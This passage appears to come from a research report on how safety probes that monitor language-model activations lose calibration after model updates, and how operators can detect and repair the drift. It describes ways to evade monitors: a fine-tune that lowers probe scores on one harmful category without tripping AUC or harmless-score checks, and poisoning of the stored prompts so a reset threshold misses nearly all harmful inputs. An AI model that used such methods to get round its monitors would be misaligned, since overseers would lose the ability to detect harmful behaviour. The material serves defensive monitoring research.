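Shire and Kim count a monitor as failing closed when its false-positive rate at least doubles after an update, and as failing open when the rate falls to half or less. A drop in the false-positive rate is a reasonable sign that the monitor is missing more harmful inputs, because a general fall in scores lowers both that rate and the share of harmful inputs caught.

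But the false-positive rate can stay the same when scores fall only on harmful inputs. In the earlier adapter example where only the harmful prompts' scores dropped, the probe missed 91% of those prompts while its false-positive rate stayed at 1%. Under Shire and Kim's definition, that probe would count as undamaged.

### Threshold drift and probability calibration

Threshold drift occurs when a probe's scores shift but its threshold stays the same, which changes its error rates. People often confuse this with a loss of probability calibration. A logistic-regression probe converts its score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The probe is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the inputs it rates as 80% likely to be harmful are harmful. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual percentages.

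A probe's probabilities and its error rates can each go wrong without the other. Suppose the threshold is 2 and an update doubles every score's distance from it. A prompt that scored 3 now scores 4, so its probability rises from 95% to 98%. One that scored 1 now scores 0, so its probability falls from 73% to 50%. Each prompt stays on its side of the threshold, so the error rates don't change. Suppose instead that 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts score above the threshold and another 20 score just below it. Adding 0.05 to every score could push those 20 above it and triple the false-positive rate, while no probability changes by much more than one percentage point.

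In practice, a probe's calibration and threshold often fail together. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) moved a compliance probe between 20 subject areas within one model of about a billion parameters. AUC barely fell, from 0.952 to 0.943, but the expected calibration error rose from 0.023 to 0.156. A threshold set for 5% false positives in one area gave a median false positive rate of 7% in the others, and 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile. Only the inputs changed in this test, but the pattern is the same as when the model changes.

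### Eighteen public updates

Shire and Kim tested nine cases in each of two phases. The first phase covered six updates from a base model to its instruct version and one from a base model to its next release, with two of these seven updates repeated on a second set of prompts. The second phase covered four new releases of instruct models and five post-training steps. For each case, they trained five probes and chose the layer using only the old model. A 1% threshold set on 1,000 harmless prompts depends on only about ten of them, so the researchers redrew the split between threshold-setting and test prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results.

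The table shows 12 of the 18 cases. The others are the step from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B and the five post-training steps, which earlier sections covered. The false-positive columns give the rate after the update divided by the rate before it.

| Update | Prompts | False positives, 1% threshold | False positives, 5% threshold | Harmful prompts caught, 1% threshold | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
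| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 5.2 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| The same | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 3.5 | 71% → 89% | 0.970 → 0.967 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 42% → 54% | 0.916 → 0.921 |
| The same | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 1.6 | 70% → 80% | 0.969 → 0.974 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 41% → 54% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
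| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 38% → 57% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 0.11 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 1.6 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | WildGuardMix | 1.0 | 0.7 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
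| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini (instruct) | WildGuardMix | 1.2 | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |

At the 1% threshold, the probe failed closed in eight of the nine first-phase cases. In the second phase, it failed closed in two cases, failed open in one and stayed within the limits in six. The table's first row is the worst case mentioned earlier, the rise from 1.01% to 15.12%. Dividing those two averages gives a factor of 15, but the table lists 17.4 because it averages the ratios from each redraw. No AUC changed by more than 0.0058.

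The first phase was less uniform than "eight of nine" suggests. In three of the eight cases, both for Llama-3-8B and one for Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio was close enough to 2 that the redraws fell on both sides of it. Shire and Kim also had no written rule for choosing the first-phase models, though they fixed the second-phase list in advance. The two phases used different input formats as well.

The changes are too large to be measurement noise, since running identical weights on two types of graphics card changed the false-positive rate by at most 0.3%. They also occur with a probe made from a small neural network. Reading the same activations, its false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of the nine first-phase cases.

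### A failure that looks like an improvement

In all ten cases of failing closed, the probe also caught more harmful prompts than before. The failure burdens users with harmless requests and whoever handles the alarms. An operator who watches the number of alarms would probably notice a fifteenfold rise. The rise is easier to miss when the probe only decides which traffic a second model examines, because the second model can clear the extra alarms, leaving a larger computing bill as the main sign of the problem.

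A probe's failure is harder to notice when it misses harmful prompts than when it flags harmless ones. In the update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. If the probe screened a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, it would catch 370 a day instead of 740.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 550 |
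| Harmful requests caught | 738 | 365 |
| Harmful requests missed | 262 | 635 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 7% | 40% |

Staff who review the alarms would see far fewer of them, and a much larger share would be genuine, so all the evidence they had would suggest that the new model had improved the monitor.

If scores are roughly normal and their spread didn't change, both error rates imply that scores fell by a little under one standard deviation. The input format didn't change in this update, so it can't have caused the drop. But the update did change how the model encodes word positions and removed a limit on how far back its attention reaches, and Shire and Kim didn't separate the effects of those changes from those of the new weights.

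The two most extreme results both involve Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1. Scores rose sharply from the base model to v0.1, and fell from v0.1 to v0.2. Perhaps prompts score unusually high on v0.1, and v0.2 returned to a more typical level. The two comparisons used different probes and input formats, so their results can't be combined to test this.

One clear case of failing open is little evidence of how often it happens. The paper also describes an anonymous 2026 study, *Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression*, in which a harmfulness probe flagged fewer prompts at its fixed threshold after pruning deleted two of every four weights.

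### Why a check on AUC misses the damage

In the first phase, Shire and Kim applied Duan's criteria for a big drop (an AUC loss of at least 0.05) or an unusable probe (a final AUC below 0.70) at every second layer, which gave 156 results. The false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved in about 103 of them. The AUC criteria flagged two of these (1.9%) and none of the others.

This happens because AUC and the false-positive rate respond to different changes. With normally distributed scores and a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, raising every score by 0.27 standard deviations doubles the false-positive rate but leaves AUC unchanged. To lower AUC by 0.05, an update would have to remove about 20% of the separation between the classes if AUC started at 0.917, or about 27% if it started at 0.978. In the 18 cases above, no update changed the separation by more than about 5%, but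 11 at least doubled or halved the false-positive rate.

Other indirect checks fail for similar reasons. Across the 156 results, the drop in AUC was only weakly related to the change in the false-positive rate (rank correlation 0.37, with an interval that includes zero). The update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B tripled the false-positive rate, yet a similarity measure that ignores rotation was at least 0.993 at every layer.

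Stricter thresholds are more sensitive to a shift. A shift of 0.36 standard deviations doubles the false-positive rate at a 5% threshold, but 0.27 is enough at 1% and 0.21 at 0.1%. Consistent with this, most ratios in the table are closer to 1 in the 5% column. At the 5% threshold, the probe failed closed in only 5 of the 18 cases and failed open in one.

A looser threshold isn't safer, however. When a 1% rate triples, users get two more false alarms per hundred harmless requests, and when a 5% rate rises by 80%, they get four more. Shire and Kim also tested whether the threshold missed its target by more than it did on the old model, where the only error comes from sampling. By that standard, they found damage in two of seven updates at 1% and in six of seven at 5%. Sampling error is smaller at 5% because the threshold depends on more prompts, but they found that this explains only part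 of the difference, and they can't explain the rest.

### What the mean and spread explain

An earlier section described how Shire and Kim explain most of these changes from the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be their mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the values afterwards. The model moves each old score f to

f̃ = μ₁ + (f − μ₀) σ₁/σ₀

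and counts how many of the moved scores reach the threshold T. A prompt's moved score reaches T exactly when its old score was at least

T′ = μ₀ + (T − μ₁) σ₀/σ₁

So keeping the threshold T on the new model is like keeping the old model and changing the threshold to T′. The calculation uses the old scores themselves, so it doesn't assume a normal distribution.

In the earlier example, harmless scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.33. If an update raises the mean to 0.6 and the standard deviation to 1.25, T′ is (2.33 − 0.6)/1.25 = 1.38. For normal scores, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 8.3%. The shift alone would raise it to 4.2% and the wider spread alone to 3.1%, so together they add more false alarms than the sum of their separate effects.

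The first phase shows how much the spread matters. The false-positive rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in 120 of the 156 results. The model came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 103 of those 120, while a version that ignored the spread and used only the shift in the mean did so in 32. Shire and Kim developed the model on this data, so it fits better here than it would on new data. The second phase is a fairer test because they registered their predictions first. The typical error in that phase was about 6%, but it was larger where the rate had moved.

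The model is least reliable when a probe fails open. When the researchers added a constant to every score, its predictions were within a factor of 1.5 in only 66% of cases, and every miss followed a downward shift. They suspected that the harmless scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, but their data didn't support this. Very low rates are also hard to measure. With 2,000 harmless test prompts, a single flagged prompt gives a rate of 0.05%.

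### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

The extra false alarms are unevenly distributed. The table shows how often Tsatsos's base-model probes, at their default threshold, flagged OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound alarming, before and after distillation.

| Model | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29% |
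| Their four distilled successors | 38% to 68% |

The probes' AUC on OR-Bench changed by only −0.015 to +0.042 between the base models and their distilled successors. Tsatsos didn't set the threshold for a target error rate, so the rise in false positives doesn't show that the probes missed a 1% target. Such a rise would still affect people asking harmless questions about drugs, weapons or violence.

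The same thing happened when Mistral-7B was updated from base to instruct, with the probe's threshold set for 1% false positives. The layer-16 probe flagged 48.0% of XSTest's safe prompts after the update, up from 5.3%. An overall false-positive rate averages such prompts with ordinary ones, so even an operator who measures it could underestimate the harm to users who send them.

Tsatsos also found that a threshold can fail when the prompts change, even if the model stays the same. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts on the same base models, because the probes gave the OR-Bench prompts lower scores.

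### A reusable direction with a broken threshold

Tsatsos concludes that probes are reusable, while Shire and Kim find that they break. Both studied harmfulness probes on successors of base models, but they tested different parts of the probe. AUC depends only on the weight vector w and the input scaling, whereas the probe's decisions also depend on T − b, the threshold minus the offset. An update can leave w usable but make the old value of T − b wrong.

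*The Base Case*, the anonymous study of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B mentioned earlier, argues that probes trained on the base model withstand later training best, but the same experiments show that their thresholds drift. The study set those thresholds for 5% false positives, so the drift isn't limited to the strict thresholds that Shire and Kim emphasise.

Fine-tuning that weakens a model's safety training produces the same pattern. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 72 cases in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. The frozen probe's AUC stayed between 0.750 and 0.995, but accuracy at the frozen threshold was at most 60% in 49 of the cases.

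A new threshold can't fully restore a probe's performance if the update also damaged how it ranks inputs. A small drop in AUC can hide a large drop in detection. In Duan's benchmark, the harmfulness monitor's median AUC loss was 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts it could catch with 1% false positives fell by a median of 10 percentage points. For the high-stakes monitor, the corresponding losses were 0.014 and almost 12 points. Resetting the threshold would not recover these detection losses, because they are measured at a fixed false-positive rate. The figures are imprecise because Duan's test sets are small.

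### Wouldn't any operator retest the probe?

A good retest of the safety monitor after the model changes would catch most of these failures, so they might threaten only careless companies. In the basic test, an operator measures the false-positive rate by running about 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting those that reach the threshold. For a service with a million requests a day, this adds 0.1% to one day's computing. The test needs no new labels, but the operator must have kept the prompts as well as their old scores.

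Whether an operator notices the failure depends on what they measure. Someone with a labelled test set might well compute AUC, but an AUC check would have passed all 18 of Shire and Kim's cases. Duan recommends retesting after every fine-tune, and proposes predicting which monitors are most likely to fail so that operators can check those first. But Duan's method predicts the loss in AUC, so a company that tested only the monitors flagged this way could skip those whose thresholds had drifted.

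The choice of test prompts matters as much. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of a linear probe on Llama-2-7B-chat to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of ordinary instructions. With the same model and threshold, the probe flagged 19.8% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. An operator who retests on curated instructions could therefore measure a false-positive rate of 5% when the rate for real users is about four times that. Prompts from the service's own users would be better, though privacy rules may limit how long a company can keep them.

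A fresh sample of 1,000 prompts can also be too small to show whether a 1% flag rate has doubled. It usually contains between 4 and 17 flagged prompts if the true rate is still 1%, and between 12 and 29 if the rate is now 2%, so a count of 15 fits either. With 5,000 prompts, the ranges are about 36 to 64 and 80 to 120, which don't overlap.

The operator can measure missed attacks directly only with labelled harmful prompts, and needs enough of each kind because an average can hide the loss of one category. Shire and Kim caused such a loss by fine-tuning a Mistral chat model to lower the probe's scores on one category of harmful prompt. For one of the three categories they tried, three of five attempts cut detection by at least 10 points without triggering either the AUC check or a check on the harmless prompts' scores. Counting detections separately for each category of labelled prompt exposed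 all three, but the researchers designed that test after seeing the attack and haven't tried it against an attacker who knows about it.

The compute needed for retesting becomes an obstacle when updates are frequent. A company that hosts 1,000 customers' adapters and runs four monitors on each has 4,000 thresholds to test. Each test requires a pass through the adapted model, though one pass can serve all of an adapter's monitors that read the same prompts. Operators may also not know that the model has changed. Shire and Kim assume that the operator didn't schedule the update and doesn't know what data went into it. A company that trains its own models can avoid this by requiring a retest before each release. An operator who adapts someone else's model, or serves whichever version the developer currently publishes, has to record exactly which version of the weights each threshold was set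 for to know when a test is due.

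## How can a stale probe be brought up to date cheaply?

If a stale probe still ranks prompts well, the repair that takes the least work is a new threshold, which an operator can set by running about 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model. A probe that has become worse at ranking needs either a map between the old and new activations or a refit, and then a new threshold. These repairs have been tested on open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

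### Checking for threshold drift

Shire and Kim propose an "estimated-rate check" that needs only the updated model and the stored harmless prompts, with no new labels. The operator runs the prompts through the updated model and takes the mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ of the frozen probe's scores. If μ₀ and σ₀ are the values before the update and T is the threshold, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

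G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The check raises an alarm when G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Shire and Kim tested it on the 156 layer results from their first phase, estimating G from one set of harmless prompts and measuring the real change on another. They counted a result as damaged if the real rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

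| Check | Damaged results caught | Undamaged results cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated-rate check | 92% | 90% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores | 97% | 54% |
| Duan's AUC criteria | 2% | 100% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distributions of old and new scores, so it also reacts to changes that don't affect the threshold. With 1,000 harmless prompts, counting those that reach the threshold works about as well as estimating the rate from the mean and standard deviation of the scores, but estimating should help with fewer prompts. About ten of 1,000 harmless prompts reach a 1% threshold, so a count has a standard error of about 31% of the rate. The mean and standard deviation use every prompt, which cuts the error to about 16% if the scores are normally distributed. With 200 prompts, G ranked results by damage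 better than counting did.

The check did worse than its averages in two cases. For Qwen2.5-7B, it caught only about one in three damaged layers, and for the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, it wrongly flagged two of three undamaged ones. Because it uses only harmless prompts, it also misses a drop in scores that affects only harmful ones.

### Choosing which probes to check first

An operator with thousands of monitors may want to know which are most at risk of degrading before running any prompts. Duan trained regression models to predict how much AUC a frozen probe would lose, using inputs available before anyone evaluates the updated model. These included the kind of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's performance on the old model, and geometric measures such as the distance between the two classes' average activations.

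Duan compared these predictors with lookup tables, which predict the average loss of similar cases in the training data. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses on cases left out of training.

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One of the two models | 0.643 | 0.669 |
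| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

The learned predictors beat the tables by more than Duan's preset margin of 0.05 in every row except the models row. When operators could recheck only 30% of cases, ranking cases by predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the other ways of choosing which cases to recheck.

The gain may not justify the work for a small operator. Training a predictor takes labelled measurements from many past updates, and in Duan's results, basic facts about the model, monitor, update and layer alone gave a correlation of 0.669, compared with 0.703 for all the inputs together. Using the predictor also requires knowing what kind of update is coming, and someone who relies on another company's model may not know that. Since the predictor estimates AUC, it can't replace the threshold check.

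### Setting a new threshold

To reset a probe's threshold, an operator scores the stored harmless prompts on the updated model and applies the original rule again. If the target false-positive rate is 1%, the new threshold is the lowest score that at most 1% of those prompts reach. The probe's weights, offset and input scaling stay the same.

In Shire and Kim's nine first-phase cases, this brought the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target on average. Fresh prompts from the same source gave 0.96 to 1.02 times the target. With the same method, a small neural-network probe's false-positive rate came within a factor of two of its target in all nine cases.

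Detection depends on how well the updated model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In most cases, the probe caught about as many harmful prompts as before the update, or more. But in the Mistral-7B update from base to instruct, detection fell from 40% to 35% on one dataset and from 71% to 63% on the other. The frozen threshold caught more, but only by also flagging many more harmless prompts.

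Here is an invented example with 1,000 stored harmless prompts.

1. On the old model, the prompts' scores have mean −4.0 and standard deviation 1.5. The tenth-highest score is −0.5, so the threshold is −0.5.
2. On the updated model, the same prompts have mean −3.1 and standard deviation 1.8.
3. The old threshold was 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and is now 1.44 above it. The normal tails are 0.98% and 7.4%, so G is about 7.6 and the check raises an alarm.
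4. The operator sorts the new scores. The tenth-highest is 1.1, which becomes the new threshold.

Suppose harmful prompts had a mean of −0.25 before the update and 1.4 after it, with the same standard deviations as harmless ones. The old threshold caught 57% of them before the update and would catch 85% now. The new threshold would catch 57%, because the class means are still 2.5 standard deviations apart. If the harmful mean had risen only to 0.5, the new threshold would catch 37%. The false-positive rate would still be back on target, but the probe would need a repair other than a new threshold.

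The new threshold is an estimate. With 1,000 prompts, the true false-positive rate will usually fall between about 0.5% and 1.7%, and it has nearly an even chance of exceeding 1%. An operator with a strict limit could set the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead, which gives about 97% confidence that the rate is below 1% but catches fewer harmful prompts. With 5,000 stored prompts, the standard error falls from 31% of the 1% target to 14%.

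### How representative must the stored prompts be?

The stored prompts should come from the same mix of harmless requests that the probe will receive in use. Shire and Kim drew their stored and test prompts from the same datasets, which is the favourable case. According to them, *The Base Case*, the anonymous study of OLMo-3 and Apertus, found that a reset restores the rate only when the harmless inputs come from the population used to validate the original threshold.

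Leaving a small group out of the data used to set a threshold can raise the false positive rate substantially. Suppose 90% of harmless requests have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the other 10%, about medicines or chemistry, have mean 1.5 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33, set using only the first group, flags 1% of that group but 20% of the second, or 2.9% of harmless requests overall.

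An update can also change a probe's flagging rate more for some groups of prompts than for others, so a prompt set that was good enough for the old model may not be for the new one. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, for example, Shire and Kim's probe flagged 1.2 times as many ordinary harmless prompts as before, but 2.2 times as many of XSTest's safe prompts. Measuring the flagging rate separately for sensitive topics, different languages and long documents would reveal these differences if each group has enough prompts.

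The stored prompts must also be protected from tampering. The rule allows ten prompts at or above the threshold. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 prompts with the highest-scoring harmful ones, these took all ten places. The new threshold rose above nearly all harmful prompts, and the probe caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of them.

Live traffic is a poor substitute for stored prompts when resetting a probe's threshold. One method finds the old threshold's rank among the scores of 1,000 unlabelled requests, then sets the new threshold to the score at the same rank after the update. When 1% of requests were harmful both before and after the update, the false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.09 times its target. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the extra harmful requests took the top ranks and pushed the threshold up. The false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and on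 most of the updates the probe caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts.

### Re-centring and re-scaling the inputs

If a probe standardises its inputs, an operator can replace the stored means and standard deviations with ones measured on the updated model and keep the weights and threshold. Replacing only the means adds the same constant to every score, which is equivalent to moving the threshold. Replacing the standard deviations also changes how much each coordinate counts, which can change how inputs are ranked.

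The prompts used to measure the new values need the same balance of classes as the original training set.

| Prompts used to re-standardise | False-positive rate divided by target |
|---|---|
| The probe's training prompts, half of them harmful | 1.01 to 1.71 |
| Traffic with 1% harmful prompts | 4.74 to 24.36 |

Replacing the probe's original means with means computed from traffic made it worse than leaving it unchanged in eight of nine cases. The original means lie midway between harmful and harmless prompts, but the traffic means lie close to the harmless ones, so the replacement raises every score. If the classes are 2.5 standard deviations apart, scores rise by about 1.25 standard deviations, and a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts would then flag 14%.

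With balanced prompts, replacing only the means gave about 76% of the improvement (interval 64% to 91%). But someone who has the balanced training prompts and their labels could refit the probe instead. Re-standardising makes more sense when the labels are no longer available but the balance is known, or when there are too few examples to fit new weights.

### Mapping new activations back to the old ones

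Realignment fits a map from the updated model's activations to the old model's, so that the old probe can be used on the output. Fitting the map requires both models' activations on the same unlabelled prompts, so the operator must still have the old model or its stored activations.

Let hᵢ be the old activation for prompt i and h′ᵢ the new one, with each set centred on its mean. A ridge map is the matrix A that minimises

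Σᵢ ‖Ah′ᵢ − hᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖²

where λ penalises large entries. An orthogonal, or Procrustes, map minimises the first term alone, but A can only rotate or reflect. To find it, write Σᵢ hᵢh′ᵢᵀ as USVᵀ by singular value decomposition, and take A = UVᵀ. When there are fewer prompts than coordinates, many such maps fit equally well, and Shire and Kim use the one closest to leaving the activations unchanged.

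Realignment adds no work to each request. If w is the old probe's weights and A is the linear map from the updated model's activations h′ back to the old model's, the score w·(Ah′) equals (Aᵀw)·h′. The operator can therefore compute the new weights Aᵀw once, along with an offset for the activation means, and discard the map. Because realignment copies the old probe's scores, it also tends to copy the old probe's mistakes, and it can't recover information that the update removed.

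Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update and layer. Of these, 105 needed no repair. In all of the other 111, realignment recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70.

| Monitor | Combinations repaired, out of 54 | AUC before the update | AUC after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 51 | 0.855 | 0.853 to 0.861 |
| Harmfulness | 27 | 0.951 | 0.954 to 0.958 |
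| High-stakes | 24 | not given | not given |
| Refusal-compliance | 9 | not given | not given |

The success criterion is lenient, since a probe whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.75 could pass with little improvement. But the privacy and harmfulness probes recovered nearly all their lost AUC. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the recovery depended on fitting the map to correctly matched pairs.

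Shire and Kim fitted both kinds of map to the stored harmless prompts and kept the old threshold. AUC stayed high in every case, but false-positive rates were often off target by more than a factor of 1.5.

| Updates | Ridge map: off target | Orthogonal map: off target |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second phase | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| LoRA fine-tunes | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

### Why realignment passed one test and failed the other

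The two studies agree about ranking but measured different things. Duan's test measures only AUC, so a probe that passes may still have the wrong false-positive rate. None of Shire and Kim's frozen probes had lost enough AUC to count as stale, so there was little for realignment to fix.

The example below uses the same normally distributed scores as earlier sections, with a threshold of 2.33. A model update weakens the probe's ranking. A ridge map then restores the ranking but shrinks every score by a fifth.

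| State of the probe | Harmless scores (mean, SD) | Harmful scores (mean, SD) | AUC | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0, 1 | 2.5, 1 | 0.96 | 1.0% | 57% |
| After the update, frozen | 0, 1 | 1.25, 1 | 0.81 | 1.0% | 14% |
| Realigned, old threshold | 0, 0.8 | 2.0, 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 34% |
| Realigned, new threshold | 0, 0.8 | 2.0, 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.0% | 57% |

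The result in the third row is a complete success by Duan's criterion, but its false-positive rate is a fifth of the target. Resetting the threshold without realigning would have left the probe catching 14% of harmful prompts. This probe needs to be realigned first, and then its threshold needs to be reset.

A ridge map tends to shrink scores because its penalty pulls predictions towards the average, and because it can't predict the part of the old activation that the new activation no longer determines. Shire and Kim's tests give this explanation mixed support. The spread of scores after each map fell outside the ranges they had predicted. In an earlier analysis with weakly regularised probes, the orthogonal map, which can't shrink activations, beat the ridge map as they had predicted. With the probes they selected for the main study, it did better in only two of seven updates.

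Realignment doesn't always restore the ranking either. Shire and Kim report that the anonymous study *Fighting the Drift* found that realignment closed much of the gap to a refit probe across post-training stages, but sometimes fell short or made the probe worse. An operator with labelled prompts should check the AUC before and after realigning.

### Rebuilding the probe from a few examples

Leask and Al Moubayed, in *Probing by Analogy*, express a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's own activations while maintaining performance. If x₁ to x₁₀ are the chosen inputs and c₁ to c₁₀ their weights,

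w = c₁h(x₁) + … + c₁₀h(x₁₀)

This suggests that an operator can update the probe by running the same ten inputs through the updated model and combining the new activations with the old weights. The operator needs to store only the ten texts and their weights, and doesn't need the old model or any labels.

For example, let the probe w be the activation of one input minus that of another, (2, 0) − (0, 0) = (2, 0). If an update rotates every activation by a quarter turn and then adds (5, 5), the two activations become (5, 7) and (5, 5). Their difference is (0, 2), the correctly rotated probe. The shift cancels because the weights on the two activations, 1 and −1, add up to zero.

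A plain weighted sum is not enough if the update also stretches some directions. A difference w between activations then becomes Aw, whereas a probe with weights w should become (A⁻¹)ᵀw. One can solve this by first whitening each model's activations, so that they vary equally in every direction. Any invertible linear change then becomes a rotation, which the weighted sum handles correctly. Whitening needs a good estimate of the covariance matrix, which takes many more unlabelled activations than the ten examples.

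Leask and Al Moubayed report that affine transformations, which combine a linear map with a shift, do not affect their probes. They also find that simple transformations partly explain why some base-model probes do poorly on fine-tuned models. An operator who repairs a probe by correcting for these transformations would therefore need another remedy for the remaining loss, and would still have to set a new threshold.

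### Refitting with labels

If some labels are available, the update that takes the least work is to adjust the probe's scores without changing its direction. An operator can fit a scale and an offset to a few labelled prompts, so that a score of, say, 3 again corresponds to the right probability of harm. This can't improve how the probe ranks prompts, because a positive scale and an offset leave the order of the scores unchanged.

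Fitting new weights can improve the ranking, but the number of examples needed depends on how widely the classes are separated. With n prompts per class, the estimated difference in means has a cosine with the true one of about

1 / √(1 + 2d/(nρ²))

where d is the activation's width and ρ is the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation of one coordinate. This follows from the same assumptions as Varshney's formula for sampling noise. For harmfulness in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where ρ was at least 33 and the width is 1,536, 32 prompts per class would give a cosine of about 0.96. For a weak concept with ρ = 3 and a width of 4,096, the same number would give 0.18. In the second case, it would be better to start from the old or realigned weights and penalise large departures from them.

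Duan's repair procedure included score adjustment, classifiers fitted on a few labels and full retraining as later steps. Realignment always met the criterion first, so the study doesn't show how well these steps work as repairs. In a separate test described earlier, probes retrained on the updated activations recovered nearly all of the lost AUC.

Fully retraining the probe may take little work if the operator kept the original training set. A request for bomb-making instructions is still harmful after an update, so its label still applies. Shire and Kim trained each probe on 3,200 prompts, which would need to be run through the new model once. Retraining also lets the operator choose a new layer. In Shire and Kim's tests, though, a retrained probe's AUC was usually within 0.01 of the frozen probe's, so for those updates, setting a new threshold on the frozen probe gave most of the benefit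 of retraining.

Labels that describe the model's own behaviour don't carry over in the same way. To retrain a probe that detects unsafe replies, an operator needs replies from the updated model and new labels for them. An automatic labeller reduces this work. Bakker and Louizos labelled each model's replies with Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model built to classify unsafe text. However, a probe trained on such labels can learn the labeller's mistakes. As with the original probe, testing the retrained one usually takes more work than fitting it.

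### Probes designed to survive updates

An operator can also prepare for updates when first training the probe. Bakker and Louizos replace the activation with its angles to a fixed set of example activations, which they call anchors. For anchor activations a₁ to aₖ, the new inputs to the probe are

zⱼ = arccos(h·aⱼ / (‖h‖ ‖aⱼ‖))

for j from 1 to k. The probe has one weight per anchor, and changing the length of an activation has no effect on its score. In the "global" version, h and each anchor join the activations from several layers into one long vector. The "local" version uses a single layer.

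They tested these probes on the LoRA and QLoRA refusal fine-tunes described earlier. For each model, the table shows the range of average AUC changes across four kinds of update. The "new anchors" columns use anchor activations from the updated model instead of the original.

| Model | Ordinary probe | Global, old anchors | Global, new anchors | Local, old anchors | Local, new anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
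| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.098 to −0.080 | −0.042 to −0.033 | −0.065 to −0.032 | −0.074 to −0.040 | −0.076 to −0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.081 to −0.048 | −0.012 to −0.001 | −0.015 to −0.002 | −0.130 to −0.065 | −0.067 to −0.033 |

Global anchored probes lost much less AUC after the update than ordinary ones. They also reached an AUC of about 0.99 on the original model, so anchoring did not reduce performance there.

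Much of these probes' benefit may come from joining six layers rather than from using angles, since damage at one layer matters less when the probe also reads five others. If an update rotated all activations together, new anchors would rotate too and leave every angle unchanged, so switching to them should have helped. It did help the local probes on the larger model, but it made no consistent difference to the global ones. With the old anchors, the local probes also lost more AUC than ordinary probes on the 7-billion-parameter model. Training an ordinary probe on the same six joined layers would test whether joining layers explains the benefit.

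The update experiments measured AUC, so they don't show whether an anchored probe's threshold still works. Results from moving anchored probes between model families give reason for caution. On one safety task, a small neural-network probe's AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.890, while the share of positives it caught at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 99.5% to 76.0%.

Unlike a new threshold, anchoring lets the same probe run on a successor with longer activation vectors, because the number of inputs depends on the number of anchors and not on the model's width. The operator first has to run the anchor texts through the successor. Transfer to an unrelated model can still fail. When Bakker and Louizos moved a probe for the correctness of maths answers to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, its AUC was about 0.52. Probes trained on that model reached about 0.79, so the old probe failed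 to detect information that was present in the model's activations.
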